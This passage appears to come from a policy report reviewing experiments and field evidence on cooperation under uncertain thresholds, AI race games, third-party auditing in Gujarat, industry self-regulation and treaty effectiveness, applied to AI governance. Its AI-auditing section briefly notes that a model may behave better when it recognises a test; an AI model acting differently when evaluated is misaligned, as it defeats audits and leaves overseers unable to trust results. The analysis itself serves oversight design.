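Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate and varied what they knew about the danger. They put 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

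Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when they knew its size and knew that they needed exactly 150 chips to prevent it. All ten did so when the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. None of the ten groups avoided the loss when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and none did when both the threshold and the loss were uncertain. The average group bought 151 chips when it knew both numbers and 77 when it did not know the threshold.

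The value of a single chip explains the collapse. With a known threshold of 150, the obvious plan is for each player to buy 15 chips. A player who then buys one fewer expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, so a €1 chip returns €0.20. The group as a whole gains €2 per chip and would do best to buy all 200, but each member does better by leaving the purchase to others. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the loss has no such effect, because the average loss is still €15.

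The same reasoning predicts how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip pays for itself only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five versions of the game, each played by ten groups of ten players.

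| Threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 for certain, the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | None, though one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

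Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. The figures in the first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the second paper probably reuses those groups, and the three middle rows are the new evidence.

The collapse is less complete when players meet over several rounds. In a ten-round game, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold generally did harm, but groups facing it still had roughly a 42 per cent chance of success. The harm was worst under ambiguity, when players did not know how likely each possible threshold was. This last finding is less secure, because some studies find that ambiguity makes things worse and others find no significant difference, according to a short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown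 unknowns*.

Rocha (2019) reports a different result from a game in which 256 Colombian fishers decided how much to take from a shared stock. They fished less when the stock had a threshold below which it would decline, and they still did so under uncertainty. Rocha concludes that the results contradict the premise that uncertainty breaks down cooperation. But the analysis counts the fish people took, whether before or after crossing a threshold, so it doesn't directly measure whether groups avoided crossing it. The fishers also had experience managing a shared resource, which most students lack. An uncertain threshold may well be better for cooperation than none, as some of the student experiments also found, and still be much worse than a known one.

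### Whether warnings restore cooperation

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better science could solve the problem of uncertainty. The 240 participants, at an Australian university, played in groups of six, and each could contribute up to $40 over ten rounds. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range, either to $84–156 or to $108–132.

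Groups that knew the threshold had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42 per cent for groups that remained uncertain about it. The vaguer warning made no difference, with the chance at 38 per cent. The precise warning significantly raised contributions in the second half of the game and increased the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 61 per cent, but each version had only ten groups, so that improvement in success could be luck.

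Even with the precise warning, most groups paid too little to be sure of avoiding disaster. They aimed for about $120, the middle of the new range, which gave them an even chance of disaster. A player who had paid $20 would keep $20 if the group succeeded and $2 if it failed, or $11 on average. If everyone had paid $2 more, the group would have reached $132 and each player would have kept $18 for certain. Only two of the ten groups paid that much.

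A warning may also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026), with 750 online players in groups of five and 25 groups in each version. Some groups began with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was about 150. Their contributions jumped, and every group that received the more precise of two warnings reached 100 tokens, the middle of the original range. But only 36 per cent of those groups reached 150, as did 28 per cent of the groups that received the vaguer warning. Among groups that had faced an uncertain threshold averaging 150 from the start, 28 per cent reached it.

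The late start helps to explain this. A group could contribute at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that had contributed 50 by halfway could reach 150 only if every player paid the maximum in every remaining round. But timing does not explain everything, because only 64 per cent of groups succeeded even when they knew from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens. Meeting that target took three-quarters of their money. The lower target of 100 took half, and every group that knew it had that target succeeded. A clear threshold evidently works better when it costs less to avoid.

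Warnings in these experiments changed behaviour without reliably preventing disaster. The pledges players made after the halfway point predicted what their groups eventually paid, but their pledges at the start did not. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore suggest that a precise climate warning should oblige countries to submit new commitments. If evidence of a new dangerous capability emerged, an AI agreement could similarly require each developer to restate what it will do.

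### Changing what people negotiate about

Other experiments keep the danger the same and change the rules for dealing with it. In a study by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, described by Hurlstone and colleagues, a computer made the three poorer members of each group pay heavily in the first three rounds while the three richer members paid nothing. Groups tended to keep this pattern once they could choose freely, an example of path dependence. When players could announce their intended payments, the richer ones often promised to make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and many more groups avoided the loss. In another study, Milinski and colleagues found that adding a target halfway through modestly improved the chance of meeting the final one.

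Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, compared three kinds of negotiation. In the first, players promised individual contributions, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. In the second, they negotiated a joint package with a different obligation for each party, as countries tried to do in the Kyoto Protocol. In the third, they negotiated one commitment that would apply equally to everyone, such as a minimum carbon price. The first two had only limited success. The uniform commitment produced more cooperation, whether the experimenters enforced agreements or the players had to uphold them themselves.

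In the chip game, when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a player who promises one more expensive chip pays €1 and gets back €0.20. A player who proposes that all ten members buy one more also pays €1, but gets back €0.20 from each of the ten chips, or €2 in all. Self-interest then favours a higher commitment, even though players know no more about where the threshold lies. Players are still tempted to cheat, because secretly skipping the extra chip saves a net €0.80.

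For AI, a uniform commitment might be a fixed number of weeks of outside testing before any developer releases a frontier model. A single number is easy to compare and gives each party less room to ask for special treatment. But the parties in an AI race differ more than players in a laboratory do. A developer that is behind may object that equal delays preserve its rival's lead, and the same rule may burden one state much more than another.

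Agreements need not all be global. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* (2022) used student volunteers to compare global cooperation alone with cooperation at both global and smaller scales, and the results favoured the combination. This agrees with Elinor Ostrom's field evidence for nested institutions, though the experiment tested a much simpler arrangement than those she studied.

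### An AI race in the laboratory

In most of these games, players work together to prevent a loss. Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) studied a competitive game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysing the choices of 338 online participants in 172 pairs. Each participant ran a company, chose between safe and unsafe development in every round, and could see the rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

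A safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately: 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. After five rounds, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending with each further round, and the average length was nine rounds. The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and a tie split the prize. A company that won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings. This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

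Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before the experiment. They expected people to develop more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and people's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were common at every level of risk and almost equally frequent at 60 and 90 per cent. They were more frequent in the 10 per cent version, added later, but the difference was not statistically significant in the analysis of the later rounds.

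The scoring helps explain the first result. A company faced the full 90 per cent risk only if it was unsafe in every round. If its rival is safe throughout a nine-round game, a company that is also safe ties and earns 59 points. A company that is unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, but with a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, so it averages about 99 points. When the maximum risk is only 10 per cent, two companies that are unsafe throughout average 61 points each, slightly more than two safe ones, so unsafe development does not leave them collectively worse off.

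The results did not support the registered predictions, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The rival's previous move was the strongest predictor of a participant's choice. When the two companies were level and a participant had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. Participants whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later, though this link was only marginally significant in the fullest analysis.

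The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Right after both companies had chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this estimate is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The estimates imply that being ahead did not reduce unsafe play at all right after a participant had chosen unsafely against a safe rival.

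These patterns are exploratory, and Fernández Domingos and Han caution against interpreting them as causal because each move depends on the whole history of the game. Every participant also had a rival, so there is no comparison group without competition. Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted a computer model in which simple strategies spread by imitation. The model reproduces the broad differences between risk levels, but it fits best when success has very little influence on which strategies spread, so it adds little support.

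The experiment nonetheless raises a problem for proposals that rely on openness. Participants had complete and free information about their rivals, and unsafe development was still common. If people copy what they see, disclosure can spread recklessness as well as care. It may need to come with a penalty, or with a commitment that makes the first unsafe move less likely, but the game tested neither. The game also left out the most important feature of catastrophic risk, harm to others, because a setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk.

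### Nearly four years of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Each turn, a team invests in research and takes up to two policy actions, which it can keep secret. A facilitator decides the outcome, and dice often determine whether the most advanced AI turns out to be safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

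The three facilitators saw races in most games. Teams playing companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Spying was widespread, and some teams signed agreements to slow down while secretly continuing their research. When the American and Chinese teams left negotiations until the end, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both, and hasty agreements often collapsed into cyber or military conflict. The best outcomes came when teams recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on rigorous verification.

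Most players showed little awareness that their early policies would limit later ones. When governments acted strongly on safety early in a game, they sometimes shifted their attention to other issues in later turns, which suggests that an early success may need protection from neglect as well as from opponents.

This is much weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. No comparison teams played under a different rule, so we can't tell how much verification, for example, improved the results. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the account. They also built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, which makes it unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. Facilitators completed the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their own views could influence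 the stories. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk.

The exercise has some strengths that the student experiments lack. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Players could also invent moves that no experimenter had listed, such as bribing a rival's researchers or using a public treaty as cover for secret work. That makes the game a good source of ideas about how an agreement might fail. An experimenter could take one such failure, give half the teams a means of inspection, and see whether the failure was less common among those teams.

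### From small sums to firms and states

Laboratory players differ from firms and states in more than the size of their stakes. States have years to negotiate, expert advisers and the means to make agreements binding, all of which would help cooperation, while laboratory players can break most pledges without penalty. But cooperation would be harder for a president who has to satisfy a legislature and may leave office before the benefits arrive, or for a company's board that answers to investors. The success rates in these experiments are therefore poor forecasts for AI. The effect of changing a rule is more likely to carry over, especially where it follows from incentives that firms and states also face.

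Larger stakes could even reverse the best-known result. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the amount of uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the loss. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, with the same costs, the limit would rise from 15.8 chips to about 158. Free-riding would then no longer be the best reply to a cooperative group when the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200. Parties that all believed they were risking extinction might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. But parties also give up more by showing restraint when the prize is economic or military dominance, and their willingness to cooperate depends on the loss they believe they face. The experiments varied the loss only between €10 and €20, so they provide little evidence about parties who disagree on whether there is any danger. Milinski's groups, which mostly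 failed when disaster was unlikely, are a better guide to that case.

In AI, the threshold is usually unknown. Climate scientists can study past changes in the polar ice sheets, which Barrett and Dannenberg use to illustrate a threshold somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. AI researchers have no record of past systems permanently escaping human control from which to estimate a similar range. The point of danger also depends on a model's safeguards, the tools it can use and what people do with it, so that point can move even if the model doesn't change. The capability thresholds in company policies mark where a developer has promised more protection, which may be well before or after the point of real danger. This uncertainty is more like ambiguity than a draw from a range with known odds, and a warning accurate to within 10 per cent seems unlikely.

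AI also differs from the collective-risk game, in which a generous player can make up for a stingy one because only the total contribution counts. If a single uncontrolled model could cause a catastrophe, extra care by nine developers would not make up for recklessness by the tenth. An agreement on that kind of risk would have to cover every developer capable of building such a model.

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the threshold is uncertain, negotiators should change incentives directly instead of relying on fear of crossing it. They suggest trade restrictions on countries that stay out of an agreement, or technical standards that become more valuable as more countries adopt them. Governments could also set their own threshold, for example by requiring an inspection before any training run above a stated size. Everyone would know where this threshold was, even if the point of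 real danger remained uncertain. But crossing it would not itself cause a disaster, so the rule would deter only developers that expected governments to detect and punish violations.

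## Field studies of auditing and industry self-regulation

An inspection rule deters violations only if inspectors report what they find. Many rules leave inspection to private auditors, and the inspected firm usually chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who reports violations may therefore lose the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a team of economists measured how much this conflict of interest matters and tested whether different rules can reduce it.

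### Auditors who worked for the factories

Gujarat's High Court set up the state's audit system in 1996, after farmers sued over factory waste in an irrigation canal. Each factory with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. The formal safeguards were strict. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. The board could close a factory that submitted no report.

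*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system had largely failed. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full set of measurements cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some. The researchers sent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did.

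The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the legal limit. They placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19 per cent. Auditors most likely made numbers up. If plants had controlled their emissions precisely enough to stay just within the law, or if regulatory capture had led the board to set the limit just above what most plants emitted, the engineers' readings would have bunched there too.

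### Four changes to the rules

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
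- Staff from engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The last change rewarded accuracy whether the findings were good or bad, so it avoided the problem that Bova and colleagues found with paying regulators for each violation they catch.

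Under the old rules, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, and auditors still reported 39 per cent of plants as just below the particulate limit, while rechecks found 14 per cent in that range. There is good evidence that the rules themselves had an effect. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

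About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the other group. J-PAL, the research network that took part in the trial, puts the cut at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants.

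The board's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70 per cent of the time. For plants less than 50 per cent over the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. An honest report gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if the board was likely to act on it.

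The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group raised the estimate, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11. Plants also knew the date of each audit, so they could run their filters harder that day. Roughly 30 per cent of plants in each group submitted no report. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers doing the rechecks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

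The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no group received the other changes without it. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor can keep a higher fee and still skip the work, and even with rechecks, a reputation for leniency still attracts clients unless auditors are randomly assigned.

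### What the regulator kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012. The High Court had created the system and had to approve any change, so the reform took effect only in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which supported the trial. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a set fee. But as of 2019 the board had still not introduced on-site rechecks, and its officials were examining the reports themselves. The officials gave no reason for the missing rechecks. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented them.

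Gujarat therefore adopted a weaker package than the one that had worked. The trial does not show how well random assignment and fixed fees perform without rechecks, but the researchers' reasoning suggests that they would be less effective.

Other states found it even harder to change. The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of the scheme but kept letting factories certify their own compliance. Neither state already had a corps of auditors, and companies could have challenged new requirements in court. Twelve years after the trial was published, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national *Environment Audit Rules*. These require random assignment of auditors and let the government bar those who falsify data, but they leave the size and payment of their fees to guidelines.

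### A market built for the purpose

The audit trial repaired an existing institution, while a later trial in and around Surat tested a new one, the world's first market for particulate emissions, which some of the same economists helped the board build (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025, *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*). All 318 plants in the trial had to install devices that measured their emissions continuously. A lottery put 162 in the market and left 156 under the old rules, which limited the concentration of dust in a plant's smoke and relied on occasional inspections.

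The board capped the total emissions of the plants in the market. It issued permits for one kilogram each, gave 80 per cent of them to the plants and sold the rest at auction. A plant that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell spare permits to one that could not. At the end of each period of four to six weeks, a plant without enough permits paid a fine of 200 rupees for every kilogram its permits did not cover. The board took the fine from a deposit each plant had paid in advance.

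Permits never sold for more than about 16 rupees per kilogram at the weekly auctions, so buying them made sense for any plant that saw even a one-in-twelve chance of paying the fine. The board also enforced the rule early on. In the first period, it ordered one plant to close for falling 3,260 kilograms short and not having posted its deposit. The plant reopened two weeks later after paying a fine of 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

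Between September 2019 and April 2021, with a long break for the pandemic, plants in the market held enough permits to cover their emissions 99 per cent of the time. Before the market opened, only 66 per cent of them had met the old concentration limit, though this comparison is rough because the two rules measure different things. Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than plants outside it, which is a sounder comparison. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading also cut the cost of achieving any given level of emissions by 11 per cent, and that the benefits, mainly fewer deaths, were at least 25 times the costs.

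Trading was only part of the reason for the lower emissions. As the board learned how cheaply plants could comply, it lowered the cap from 280 tonnes a month to 170, so the new regime was also stricter than the old one. The economists spent about a decade preparing the market with regulators and sat on the committee that oversaw it. A regulator without that help might not do as well. Gujarat has since begun setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, as *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports.

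An earlier trial in the same project may matter more for AI. Before the market existed, the researchers randomly assigned some plants to receive the monitoring devices, and the devices alone had no effect on emissions. The law allowed the board to penalise plants only on the basis of samples taken in person, so it couldn't use the violations it saw in the monitoring data as grounds for penalties.

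### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains why such a programme is hard to sustain even though one company's disaster can hurt all the others. The worst performers have the most to gain from joining, members can benefit from the programme's reputation without following its codes, and companies that stay out may still benefit from the industry's improved reputation.

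For more than its first decade, the programme relied on members' confidential self-assessments. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used data on about 1,500 companies and found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than the rest of the industry. It concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions". In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. The association could therefore point to falling emissions even if its programme had contributed nothing.

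This evidence is weaker than a trial because companies chose whether to join. Perhaps the companies whose pollution was hardest to reduce joined because they faced the most criticism, and would have improved even more slowly outside the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It uses influences on a company's decision to join that should not otherwise affect pollution at a given plant, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. It also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones. Unlike assigning membership by lottery, this method fails if those characteristics also reflect something that affects every plant, such as careless management.

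The programme may have done better on safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method and found that membership reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, companies may regulate themselves better when they bear more of the harm.

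In 2005 the association began requiring members to obtain certification from outside auditors. This may not have helped much. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' emissions remained higher than those of other plants and that their rate of decline did not detectably change. *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), published by the association, the American Chemistry Council, reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits and that members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45 per cent since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, these figures do not show what the programme achieved.

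Such disputes can last a long time. Greenstone and colleagues point out that after 15 years of studies, researchers still disagreed about how well RECLAIM, an emissions market in southern California, had worked. The plants outside the market were too different from those in it to show what would have happened without it.

### Peer pressure with a regulator behind it

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is the usual example of successful self-regulation. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, months after a reactor partially melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The institute sends teams that include staff from other companies to inspect each nuclear plant. It then rates the plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive with a poorly rated plant has to face colleagues who know that another accident could turn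 the public against all of them. Joseph Rees gives the fullest account in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

Regulation and financial incentives reinforced this pressure. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute criticised management for years with little result. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. The companies also have a financial stake in one another's safety, because federal law requires them all to help pay if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. The institute's ratings also affect what companies pay to insure their plants.

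Emergency shutdowns became much rarer during the 1980s, but nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the institute. Every nuclear operator joined, so there is no comparison group, and the federal regulator tightened its own rules after the same accident. The two layers of inspection also did not catch everything. In 2002, workers making repairs at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

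In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King lists three features shared by the more successful programmes: outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a way to revise the rules. The nuclear industry had all three, while Responsible Care initially lacked impartial checks and had no explicit sanctions.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who rechecks | What follows a bad report |
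|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody | Little, as the board distrusted the audits |
| Gujarat, trial | A lottery | A central fund | Engineering colleges | Severe penalties, mainly for the worst polluters |
| Gujarat, as of 2019 | A lottery | The factory, at a set fee | Officials, on paper only | At the board's discretion |
| Responsible Care, early years | Companies check themselves | Each company | Nobody | No explicit sanction |
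| Nuclear institute | The institute | All member companies | The federal regulator, separately | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, possible shutdown |

Only the difference between the first two rows comes from a randomised trial, and that trial cannot separate the effects of the columns. Still, the cases suggest that independent checkers matter most when someone verifies their work and acts on their reports.

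### Auditing AI developers

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and any such law has to specify who picks the auditor. Hadfield and Clark, and also Ball, propose private schemes in which the developer would choose from a list of licensed bodies. Gujarat's experience is a strong argument against this. Auditors there could also lose their certificates for lying, but under the old rules that threat did not keep them honest.

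Measurement is much harder in AI than in pollution control. Gujarat's particulate limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. No comparable equipment exists for measuring a model's dangerous capabilities. When testers check whether a model can help with biological weapons, the result depends on which questions they ask, what tools they give the model and how hard they try to elicit the ability. If two auditors disagree, one may be dishonest or less skilled, and nobody can pay auditors for accuracy without knowing which result is right. Misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, is even harder to measure. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about this risk in 2026, it had to assess an argument as well as test results.

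Advance notice also makes audits less reliable. Factories in Gujarat knew the audit date, so they could behave better that day. Similarly, an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, even if its developer is honest.

The small number of developers makes cheating harder to detect. Duflo and colleagues caught Gujarat's auditors cheating by comparing more than 500 pairs of readings from plants under the old rules. Frontier developers release far fewer models, so a cluster of test scores just below a danger threshold could easily be due to chance. Auditors are scarce too. Gujarat's lottery drew on 18 audit firms in its first year, while few outside groups can test a frontier model for the worst risks, and those groups often depend on developers for access. A lottery among three auditors would offer little protection if all three relied on the same developer. Duflo and colleagues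 suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would suit AI, but it would also give auditors and developers more time to grow close.

Some things are easier for an AI auditor to establish than others, including whether a developer ran the tests it promised, whether it left out bad results, who can copy the model's parameters and how quickly the company reported an incident. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model with the same settings. That would expose false reports, but it would not show whether the tests measured the right dangers.

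Responsible Care's mixed record suggests that outside checks are most needed to prevent harm to people who aren't a developer's customers. A developer has good reason to prevent failures that drive customers away, but less reason to prevent harm to others. AI developers also have no equivalent of the nuclear industry's shared liability, which makes companies pay for one another's disasters.

Finally, someone has to act on a bad report. Surat's fines followed a formula that left officials little discretion, and closing one factory for two weeks cost the state almost nothing. A government that halted a leading AI developer's work would face much greater costs and stronger opposition, so a threat to do so would be harder to believe.

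## The record of past treaties and controls on dual-use technology

States that sign a treaty have only one another to enforce it, whereas a government has the power to shut down a leading AI developer, even if it hesitates to do so. There are more than 250,000 treaties to learn from, including several on technologies that could kill millions of people.

### What treaties achieve on average

Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health, law and political science, spent ten years leading the first systematic review of whether treaties work. By his account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. The team pooled the 82 better studies in a 2022 paper, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce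 their intended effects*. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* also compares features of treaty design. It reports that treaties outside trade and finance did better if they included penalties, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no detectable difference. The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement among the planned comparisons, so the researchers didn't single it out just because its results looked good.

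The studies covered different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An effect of 10 with a standard error of 10 scores 1, while an effect of 1 with a standard error of 0.25 scores 4. A low score can therefore mean that a treaty did little, or that the researchers had too little data to tell. Too little data is a serious possibility for security treaties, because wars and weapons programmes are rare. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties outside trade and finance may lack rigorous studies.

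A deeper problem, as with Responsible Care, is that membership is voluntary, and the states most willing to comply are usually the most willing to sign. Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, tested how badly this can mislead researchers. They took 94 statistical analyses of outcomes that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy, and added one variable to each: whether the country belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, the GATT. Membership looked significant in about a third of the analyses, far more than the nine or ten expected by chance. It appeared to raise life expectancy by about 2 per cent, and in a similar test the convention on trade in endangered species appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1 per cent. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse.

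This casts doubt on some of the favourable results in Hoffman's review. Two of the largest intended effects it found on social and civil liberties were that the GATT reduced child labour and eased migration. Both closely resemble the false positives that Chaudoin and colleagues produced. But their test left out trade itself, so it gives no particular reason to doubt that trade treaties increase trade.

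Most kinds of treaties show no effect on average, which is harder to attribute to selection bias. If willing states are the ones that join, treaties should look more effective than they are. But selection can also make treaties look less effective. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, which may be why the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child appears to have increased child labour.

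Selection also complicates the finding about enforcement, because states accept penalties more readily when they already expect to comply. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway, and that more demanding agreements need enforcement. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) adds that a treaty can both screen out unwilling states and constrain those that join, so evidence of screening does not show that a treaty is useless.

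### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is the security treaty whose effects researchers have tried hardest to measure. It lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them. The other members promise not to acquire any and must accept inspections, known as safeguards. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

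The Non-Proliferation Treaty's record would be just as good if most members had never wanted the bomb. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining in 1991, so the treaty can hardly have caused it to give them up. Other governments may have joined reluctantly, under pressure from allies, and then found that inspectors made a secret programme too risky. Or one government may have joined sincerely and a later one regretted it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, because every government has reason to say that it never wanted the bomb.

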